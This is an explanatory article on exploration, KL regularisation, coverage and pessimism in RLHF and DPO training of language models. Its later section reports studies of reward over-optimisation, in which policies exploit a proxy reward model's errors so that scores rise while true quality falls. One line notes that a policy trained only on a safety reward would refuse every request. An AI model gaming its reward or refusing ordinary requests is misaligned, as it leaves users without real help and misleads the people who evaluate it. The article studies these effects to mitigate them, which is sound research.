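# Exploration and exploitation in online and offline preference optimisation for language models

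## What does it mean to explore when learning from preferences?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better for a given prompt, such as a question or an instruction. Researchers call the model a policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow* that it relies on comparisons because people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to pick the better of two responses.

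A comparison provides information mainly about the two responses compared and others like them, so what can be learned depends on which responses are generated and compared. Exploitation means generating responses that look good on the evidence so far, while exploration means generating responses whose quality is uncertain, at the risk that they turn out to be bad.

### From comparisons to a trained model

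Most of the field turns labels into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a prompt asks the model to explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A is a plain paragraph with reward 1. Response B suggests shining a torch through a glass of milky water and has reward 2. Response C gives the formula for the scattering of light and has reward 0. Annotators then prefer A to C with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, B to A with the same probability, and B to C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. These probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to all three rewards would not change them. The labels are also noisy by construction, so about 27% of those comparing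 A and C favour C even when annotators are careful.

Under this model, preferences cannot form a cycle. If B is preferred to a third response, and that response is preferred to C, then the preference for B over C must be stronger than either of the other two. Real annotators' preferences need not follow these rules. Dong and colleagues concede that the model may miss some of the complexity of human preference, but they regard it as a useful approximation.

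Nobody observes the true rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Training makes the observed labels as likely as possible by maximising the sum of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, set the standard order of work. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations. Labellers then ranked the resulting models' outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored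 it, and PPO shifted probability towards responses with higher scores. A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from the starting model, called the reference policy. A later shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Current recipes have more stages than InstructGPT's. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the open Tülu 3 recipe, which used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Several 2026 models add a stage that merges separately trained specialists into one model. Comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal, but developers still have to choose which responses to compare, as they did for InstructGPT.

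### Who supplies the labels, and when

Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the second and third steps can alternate, using new comparisons on the best current policy to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from PPO policies. Offline and online learning differ in how far they take this alternation. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines learning as offline if training makes no further queries to the labeller, and online if it does.

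| Setting | Responses in training | Labels from the true labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, stored pairs only (e.g. ordinary DPO) | Written before training, often by other models | All before training |
| Offline, with generation (e.g. PPO against a fixed reward model) | Written by the policy as it trains | All before training |
| Sequential online | Written during training | After every pair, followed by an update |
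| Batched online, or "iterative" | Written during training | After every large batch, followed by an update |
| Hybrid | A stored dataset plus new responses | Before and during training |

Batches are the practical choice because updating a large model is expensive. In the batched scheme of Xiong and colleagues, each round updates a pair of policies on all the data so far, draws at least a few thousand prompts, collects one response from each policy, and sends the pairs for labelling. Such projects often start from existing data. Xiong and colleagues cite Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, whose developers began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the mixture throughout, and added about 1.4 million new ones. They also report that the developers of Llama 2 and Claude typically repeated the cycle weekly, with crowdworkers talking to the newest model.

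PPO against a fixed reward model is the confusing case because it trains on new responses without collecting new preferences. The responses are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained, or a very recent version of it, generated them. But everything the run can learn about people's preferences was in the reward model before the run began. Suppose the annotators never saw an answer like C and the reward model happens to overrate formulas. PPO can then generate ten thousand formulas and get a high score for each, without receiving any feedback that would correct the mistake. Asking the annotators about those responses would correct it, but an offline method cannot do that.

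A reward model can also replace the annotator and pick the winner of each new pair, which produces a pseudo-label. Pseudo-labels can be useful, and Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because a reward model may generalise better than a policy does with the same number of samples. But pseudo-labels cannot add information about preferences that the earlier labels did not contain.

Other papers use the same words differently. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the field has no agreed definition, and it counts the reward model's output as feedback from the environment, which makes PPO online. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise uses "online" for training on samples from the current policy. The disagreement is only about terminology, but it affects how to read results. "Online beats offline" can mean that fresh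 text helps or that fresh labels help, and evidence for the first claim is not necessarily evidence for the second.

The definition by labels doesn't require a human labeller either. Xiong and colleagues treat a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth in their experiments, so using it to label a new pair counts as a real query. The case of Dong and colleagues is less clear. They could not afford human feedback during training, so they trained a preference model on open datasets and used its labels instead. They call the procedure online, but if people are the true labeller, these are pseudo-labels.

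### What a label can buy

In the blue-sky example, suppose the current policy writes paragraphs like A 98% of the time and answers like B and C 1% of the time each. If both responses in every comparison come from this policy, 96% of the labels compare two paragraphs like A. If two such paragraphs differ in reward by 0.1, an annotator picks the better one with probability 0.525. It then takes over a thousand labels for the majority to favour the better paragraph 95% of the time, and learning this preference can improve the reward by at most 0.1.

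Comparing A with B is much more productive. Eleven labels give the right majority about 95% of the time, and the possible improvement is a full point. But the policy produces this pair only about once in fifty draws, so collecting eleven such comparisons takes about 560 labels. (This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the policy stays fixed while labels arrive and ignores what a reward model can infer from similar prompts.) A learner that seeks out unusual responses also cannot tell B from C in advance. Labelling C is of almost no use, because it only confirms that a response the model almost never gives is worse than the usual one.

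Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing which answers to compare. Two garbled answers may be very hard to rank, and ranking them would not help. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) choose queries to reduce uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call exploration passive when both responses are sampled from the current policy with nothing to encourage novelty. Deliberate exploration adds a mechanism that encourages it. Their argument for this starts from the observation that recognising a good new answer is usually easier than producing one, as checking a proof is easier than finding it. An annotator could therefore reward behaviour well beyond what the model normally shows, provided that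 at least one sampled response contains it. The main dispute in this field is whether ordinary sampling produces such responses often enough.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) observes that offline learning only moves exploration to data collection, because the stored comparisons must already be diverse and informative.

### The final policy or the whole run

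How much exploration is worth paying for depends on what counts as a cost. One measure looks only at the policy that comes out at the end and asks how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. The other is regret, which adds up the shortfall over all rounds of training. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues define it for comparisons as

R(T) = Σₜ ½[(V* − V(πₜ)) + (V* − V(πₜ′))],

where V* is the value of the best policy and πₜ and πₜ′ are the policies that supply the two responses in round t.

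*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who receives the worse drug is harmed, so the total harm across the trial matters. A cosmetics firm testing creams cares about the formula it finally sells, and it loses only the cost of testing the bad ones.

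Keeping regret low during learning conflicts with making the best final recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for a learner that chooses repeatedly among at least three options with fixed average rewards. The best achievable regret grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds n, which requires trying inferior options only rarely. A learner that achieves this rate cannot, in general, reduce the expected shortfall of its final recommendation faster than some power of n. Trying all options equally often makes that shortfall shrink exponentially fast but leads to large regret. This result applies when n is large. For small or moderate n, the learner with low regret can also make the better final recommendation, and since labels are expensive, this may well be the relevant case for language models. The theorem also assumes a short list of options with directly observed scores, so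 for text it is more a reason to expect a conflict than a way to calculate its size.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show that a small change can switch an algorithm from keeping regret low to pure exploration. Their method draws a random guess at the reward function, finds a good policy for that guess, and compares its output with the previous policy's. To keep regret low, they centre the random draw on the current best estimate. For pure exploration, they centre it on zero, so that only uncertainty determines the choice, and they prove a bound on the final policy instead.

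For a language model, the right measure depends on who reads the responses. If paid annotators read them in a labelling tool, a bad response uses up only one label, and the quality of the final policy matters most. If the comparisons come from customers of a deployed product, those customers receive the bad responses that exploration produces, so regret is the better measure. Theorists use both. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures performance by regret over T rounds, while Xie and colleagues ask how many rounds it takes to reach a policy within a small distance ε of the best. A bound on one measure is of little use for judging the other until it is converted.

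### Two responses to every query

Learning from comparisons lets a learner try two responses per query, instead of one as in ordinary trial and error. The older literature on "dueling bandits" studies this setting, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) notes that comparing the best option with itself incurs zero regret but yields no information.

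In the blue-sky example, the learner knows A well and has never tried B or C. Comparing two A's gives an average regret of 1, because B, the best response, is worth one point more than A. Replacing one A with B lowers the regret to 0.5, and replacing it with C raises it to 1.5. If the new response is equally likely to be B or C, the expected regret is 1, the same as for two A's, and the learner now gets information from the label. The regrets are equal only because of the values in this example. But the familiar response always makes up half of the pair, so trying a worse response adds half as much regret as it would if that were the only response in the round.

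Regret falls further if only the better response in each pair counts, a measure known as weak regret. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, considers this measure more appropriate when the worse response does no significant harm to the pair. Under weak regret, showing A with any other response is never worse than showing A alone.

Xiong and colleagues build their online algorithm on this asymmetry. The main policy always exploits, choosing what looks best under the current reward estimate. When the existing data are too narrow, a second policy, called the enhancer, looks for responses whose comparison with the main policy's is most uncertain, within a limit on how far it may stray. At the end they keep the best version of the main policy and discard the enhancer, so its bad responses use up labels but don't reach the finished model.

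## How does the KL penalty turn preference learning into a bandit problem?

A learner needs a definition of its target policy before it can decide which responses are worth comparing. Xiong and colleagues define this target using a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a context, picks an action and gets feedback on that action alone. The action does not affect which context comes next. Here the context is a prompt and the action is a whole response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the formulation treats the response as a single action because annotators judge the finished text. When the feedback consists of comparisons between responses, the problem becomes a contextual dueling bandit.

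Each possible action is a text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A learner cannot try them all, so it has to rely on a starting model that already favours sensible text.

### The objective and its optimum

Write π(a|x) for the probability that policy π gives response a to prompt x. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

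where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's responses. The second term, also averaged over prompts, contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|x) log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets how much reward the penalty subtracts for each unit of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

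Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Xiong and colleagues add that a policy maximising only a safety reward would tend to refuse every request.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Take one prompt and drop x from the notation. Define

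π_r(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_r. So the Gibbs policy π_r is the unique optimum, and the objective's value there is β log Z. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits this result to Peters and colleagues (2010) and two later papers.

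Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a common one with reward 0, an uncommon one with reward 0.5 and a rare one with reward 1.

| Policy | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.094 | 0.02 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.968 | 4.2 |

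At β = 1, the optimal policy stays close to the reference. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues, it gives the rare response 94% of the time, while the reference gives it only 1% of the time. Yet data sampled from the reference would contain very little about that response. Among 1,000 pairs, about 818 would compare a response with itself, 162 would compare the common response with the uncommon one, 18 the common with the rare, and only two the uncommon with the rare.

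The uncommon response loses probability at β = 0.1 even though its reward is higher than the usual answer's. A response gains probability only when its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 0.546 here.

### Why the optimum stays random

In an ordinary bandit, a learner that knew all the rewards would always pick the best action, but with the KL penalty it would still randomise. If a policy never gives the common response, moving a small probability ε onto it lowers the expected reward by an amount proportional to ε, but lowers the penalty by an amount of order ε log(1/ε), which is much larger when ε is small. The optimal policy therefore gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce.

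How much this matters depends on β. A policy that always gave the rare response would score 1 − β log 100. At β = 0.1 that is 0.540, just below the optimum of 0.546. At β = 1 it is −3.6, while the optimum is 0.07.

Randomness lowers accuracy when a question has a single right answer. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a KL penalty on the full policy, the optimal policy's chance of a correct answer is strictly below one. If the reference solves a problem half the time, the Gibbs formula at β = 1 gives a success rate of 73%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to almost 100%, but keeps the policy less close to the reference.

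### What reverse KL does that forward KL does not

The penalty above is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses. As Lambert puts it, reverse KL penalises a model only where the model places probability. It is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference cannot produce. The forward KL swaps the two distributions, so it averages over the reference's responses and is infinite if the policy gives no probability to a response that the reference can produce.

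Reverse KL penalises a policy for collapsing onto a single response, although the size of the penalty depends on the response. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, concludes that the policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty, because an outcome with zero probability under the policy adds nothing to the reverse KL. The fixed distribution there is a target built from rewards, but the arithmetic is the same. The term for that outcome is zero, but the total is not, because the lost probability moves to other outcomes. In the example, collapsing onto the common response gives a KL of log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, while collapsing onto the rare one gives log 100 ≈ 4.6. Reverse KL therefore does little to stop the policy from collapsing onto responses the reference already favours, and it strongly discourages the discovery of rare answers.

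The forward-KL optimum looks quite different. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, derive the optimal policy for a broad family of penalties. For forward KL their formula becomes

π(a) = β · π_ref(a) / (λ − r(a)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.1 the three probabilities are about 0.090, 0.018 and 0.892. The common response, the worst of the three, keeps 9%, whereas reverse KL cuts it to 0.4%. As β shrinks, forward KL removes a poor response roughly in proportion to β, and reverse KL removes it exponentially fast in 1/β.

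*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that reverse KL works better than forward KL on mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL keeps the outputs more random than the task needs. This result comes from one ablation on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a task where variety has little value, so it does not show which direction is better for open-ended writing.

### From the Gibbs policy to the DPO loss

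In principle one could fit a reward model and then compute its Gibbs policy. In practice nobody can sum over every response to get Z, so PPO approaches the optimum by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the Gibbs formula for the reward:

r(x, a) = β log(π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences, so the term β log Z(x), which is the same for both responses, cancels. If a_w is the preferred response and a_l the rejected one, the usual reward-model loss turns into a loss on the policy itself:

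L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log(π(a_w|x)/π_ref(a_w|x)) − β log(π(a_l|x)/π_ref(a_l|x)) ).

In the DPO loss, β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, so fitting the policy to the labels is the same calculation as fitting a reward model.

The three responses show that the substitution works. At the β = 0.1 optimum, the rare response is 93.9 times as likely as under the reference, and the uncommon one is 0.63 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 5.0, and multiplying by β gives 0.5, the true difference in reward. The policy therefore implies the correct probability that annotators prefer the rare response to the uncommon one, σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62.

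Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues did this without the weight or the reference model, the trained model degenerated into repeating single words.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the Gibbs policy, because the amount cancels in both. The learner therefore does not need to know that amount, and reward estimates that are off only by such a shift do no harm.

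### Where a shortfall comes from

Suppose training produces an estimated reward r̂ and then the exact Gibbs policy for it, π̂. How much worse is π̂ than some other policy π, such as the true optimum? Xiong and colleagues split the gap into three parts:

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β · KL(π ‖ π̂),

where r* is the true reward and E_π averages over responses from π. To derive it, add and subtract r̂ in both objectives. What remains after the two error terms is the gap measured under r̂, and the identity for J above gives that as −β · KL(π ‖ π̂).

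The first term is large when the reward model scores the better policy's responses too low, and the second is large when it scores the learned policy's responses too high. The third term can only reduce the gap.

In the example at β = 0.1, suppose the reward model has almost no data on the rare response and scores it 0, like a typical answer. The three parts are then 0.939, −0.001 and −0.659, so the shortfall is 0.28. If the model instead scores the rare response correctly but gives the uncommon one 1 rather than 0.5, the parts are −0.028, 0.450 and −0.196, and the shortfall is 0.23.

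The two cases have similar losses, but new data affects them differently. In the first case, the learned policy gives the rare response about once in 1,400 tries, far less often than the reference did, so sampling from the policy hardly ever produces the evidence that would correct it. In the second case, the policy gives the overrated response 90% of the time, so comparing its output with the reference's repeatedly tests the mistaken score.

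The second term also poses a problem for offline learning because r̂ and π̂ come from the same data, which makes their errors statistically dependent. Xiong and colleagues address this with pessimism, which means deliberately using a low estimate of the reward.

### Coverage

The size of the reward errors on the responses a given policy would produce depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent those responses. The simplest measure of coverage is the largest ratio π(a|x)/π_data(a|x), where π_data is the policy that generated the data. If the reference policy generated the data, this ratio for the optimal policy in the example is 2.5 at β = 1 and 94 at β = 0.1. For rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio cannot exceed exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

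Xiong and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, the DPO loss guarantees convergence to the optimum only when this ratio is finite for every response. If it is infinite for the rare response, a dataset could contain a million comparisons of common with uncommon responses and none involving the rare one. The loss would then determine the relative probabilities of the first two, but a policy that gives the rare response 1% and another that gives it 99% could fit the labels equally well.

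For real text, the ratio can be finite but still enormous, because it multiplies across tokens. If each of 263 tokens becomes just 10% more likely, the whole response becomes e²⁵ times, or about 70 billion times, more likely. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites average ratios above e²⁵ in RLHF training at Anthropic. It also reports an average KL divergence of 456 between Google's 7-billion and 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, measured on 15,000 prompts. A developer who trains one model on another's responses may therefore start with extremely poor coverage.

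These ratios exaggerate the difficulty because they don't account for similarities between responses. A reward model trained on annotators' comparisons of many jokes also learns something about jokes outside its training data.

### Uncertainty about a comparison

To capture this kind of generalisation, Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is linear: a list of d numbers φ(x, a) describes each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. Each comparison then provides information about the weights along one direction, the difference between the two responses' features. Write z for such a difference and collect past comparisons in the matrix

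Σ = λI + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 is a small constant. The elliptical uncertainty of a new comparison z is √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z). The name comes from the ellipse of weights that remain plausible given the data, which is wide in directions that few comparisons have tested.

Suppose there are two features, detail and humour, with λ = 1, and that 99 past pairs differed only by one unit of detail and three only by one unit of humour. Then Σ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new pair that differs by one unit of detail has uncertainty √(1/100) = 0.1, one that differs by one unit of humour has √(1/4) = 0.5, and one that differs by one unit of each has √0.26 ≈ 0.51. Another label on humour would lower its uncertainty to 0.45, while another on detail would lower its uncertainty only to 0.0995. The formula doesn't use the labels, so a learner can calculate a pair's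 uncertainty before paying anyone to judge it.

With a linear reward, the two error terms in the shortfall combine into the error in θ multiplied by the difference between the two policies' average features. Their sum is therefore at most the elliptical uncertainty of that difference times a factor for the overall error in θ. Xiong and colleagues bound this factor with high probability.

This gives a much weaker notion of coverage. Uniform coverage requires the data to make every direction certain, whereas single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only the direction from a reference policy to the optimal one. If the best policy differs from the reference only in its level of detail, the 102 comparisons above cover it well, even though they barely tested humour.

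The number of comparisons with large uncertainty is also limited. In this two-feature case, a lemma that Xiong and colleagues use implies that at most 45 comparisons of length one or less can arrive with an uncertainty above 0.5. This limit grows with the number of features but not with the number of responses, so theorists can give guarantees for spaces as large as text. The result assumes fixed features, but a neural reward model learns its features as it trains, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that its uncertainty has no exact formula. Wu and colleagues define uncertainty more generally, as how strongly two candidate reward functions can disagree about a new pair relative to their disagreement about the old ones. This definition doesn't need fixed features, but calculating it means searching over pairs of reward functions.

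### What the formulation assumes

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) states the usual assumptions. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true scalar reward, and this reward belongs to the set of functions that the learner considers (realisability). Prompts come independently from a fixed distribution. The reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

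Each of these conditions is an idealisation. Realisability fails if no setting of the reward model matches what people value, and then more labels won't remove the error. A fixed prompt distribution fits single questions better than conversations, where the model's answer affects what the user asks next. Language models satisfy the last condition in theory, since they normally give every token a positive probability, but a response with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ will in practice never be sampled.

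Ye and colleagues replace the scalar reward with a function P(a₁, a₂), the probability that annotators prefer a₁ to a₂. This function need not come from any hidden score, so it permits the cycles that Bradley–Terry rules out. If a third of annotators rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no answer is preferred to both of the others.

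Without a reward to maximise, they define the target through a game between two policies:

J(π₁, π₂) = E[P(a₁, a₂)] − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

The first policy tries to raise this value and the second to lower it. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. When β is small enough to ignore, annotators prefer this policy's responses at least half the time against any opponent. Wang and colleagues write the equilibrium in a familiar form:

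π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(P(a, π)/β),

where P(a, π) is the chance that response a beats a random response from π itself. It is a Gibbs policy in which a win rate replaces the reward, except that the win rate depends on the policy it defines.

The choice of target changes the solution even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. For the three responses at β = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, whereas the reward-based optimum gives the rare response a probability of 0.94. Win rates differ by less than 0.25 between the best and worst responses, while rewards differ by 1, so the same β pulls the policy much more strongly towards the reference. Ye and colleagues note that replacing P by its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), removes the discrepancy, because under Bradley–Terry the log-odds equal the difference in rewards and the game splits into two copies of the original problem.

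The greater generality makes coverage harder, because the offline guarantee of Ye and colleagues requires data that represent comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every possible opponent. Their evidence that the generality is needed is also mixed. They point out that Bradley–Terry reward models agree with labels only about 70% of the time, but noisy labels alone could explain this, since even the true reward would agree with only 70% of labels on pairs whose rewards differ by 0.85. They also trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same data. The pairwise model scored 94.8% on reasoning, compared with 87.8% for the reward model, and the two scored about the same on chat and safety. This practical gain may come from reading both answers side by side, so it does not show that preferences form cycles.

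These papers use the same symbols for different quantities. Xiong and colleagues write η for the coefficient called β here, and use β for the size of a confidence set. Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues multiply the KL term by 1/η, so their η is 1/β, although Ye and colleagues call η the KL penalty coefficient. In the reward-based example, η = 0.1 gives the rare response a probability of 94% in the first convention and 1.1% in the second.

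## What can a fixed preference dataset teach, and where does it mislead?

Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons from the reference policy in the three-response example, where the best response is also the rarest, with a probability of 1%. The comparisons contain 200 draws, so the probability that the best response never appears is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The labels then provide no evidence of whether it is good or bad. There is a further 27% chance that it appears exactly once, which leaves a single label as the only evidence about it, and that label has at least a 27% chance of favouring the worse response.

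A reward model scores responses that are missing from the dataset by the features they share with responses in it. If annotators mostly preferred the longer of two short answers, the model may score a rambling answer higher still. But this extrapolation also makes reward models useful, because almost every response a policy generates is new.

Optimisation makes bad extrapolations more damaging because it favours high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly just because the reward model overrates it. Even a reward model whose errors average zero can badly overrate the response it ranks first. For example, if its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top score among 10,000 equally good responses will be about 1.9 above that response's true reward.

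### Over-optimisation in experiments

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward, called the proxy, while the true or "gold" reward stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this systematically, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators, whose labels were too expensive. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The team trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

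With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The fitted curves for the gain in gold reward were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The team chose the first formula from data with n up to 1,000, and then tested it successfully on a run with n up to 60,000. It implies that the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For PPO, the second formula puts that point at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

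Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted labels little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold reward falls. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus such noise, and the gold reward is also normally distributed with the same variance as the noise, selecting for the proxy raises the gold reward half as fast as the proxy but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that some other mechanism is involved. A natural candidate for that mechanism is that the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data.

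The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. In these experiments, however, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. The team warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

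This peak grew roughly like √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, barely more than log M (99.0%) but far more than √M (80%) or M (57%). For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M. Growth is very slow under either of these two formulas. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

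Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests a limit on how far to optimise. The KL divergence should grow no faster than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so with ten times as many comparisons it should increase by at most log 10 ≈ 2.3. For best-of-n, the divergence is about log n − 1, so n should grow at most in proportion to M. They tested the formula with best-of-n and with reweighted samples, which approximate the Gibbs policy, but they did not train a policy or use human labels.

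### DPO extrapolates too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is prone to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against those in the dataset.

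Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, and Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted this pattern well. When β was small, most runs peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. Win rates fell most for the smallest model, while IPO with the largest model showed little or no decline. Penalising length did not eliminate the decline, so longer summaries were not the only cause.

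A developer could not have spotted the decline from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate.

The DPO loss permits this behaviour because it constrains only the responses in the dataset. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a small example with responses a, b and c, whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is then

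log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β).

The loss reaches its minimum whenever π(b) = 0, no matter how the remaining probability is split between a and c. A policy can therefore fit the data perfectly while giving half the probability to c, the worst response.

The network and the optimiser affect which of these solutions training reaches. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which a small recurrent network chose a sequence of actions. They fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence from a single comparison, then trained it on that comparison. With all three losses, the network moved substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset, and both sequences in the comparison became less likely.

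The probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training, which is not necessarily a bad sign. If supervised training has already fitted the reference model to those responses, almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. In the summarisation experiments, win rates rose early in this decline and fell only later.

### Pessimism

The pessimistic offline algorithm of Xiong and colleagues first fits a reward r̂ to the stored comparisons as usual. It then calculates the elliptical uncertainty Γ(x, a) of each response relative to a baseline, usually the average features of the reference policy's responses. It needs a baseline because comparisons depend only on differences in reward.

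The algorithm can use this uncertainty in two ways. The simpler one penalises each response separately, replacing its score with

r̂(x, a) − c·Γ(x, a)

and computing the Gibbs policy for the new scores. The constant c is large enough that, with high probability, the penalised score does not exceed the true reward. It grows with the square root of the number of features.

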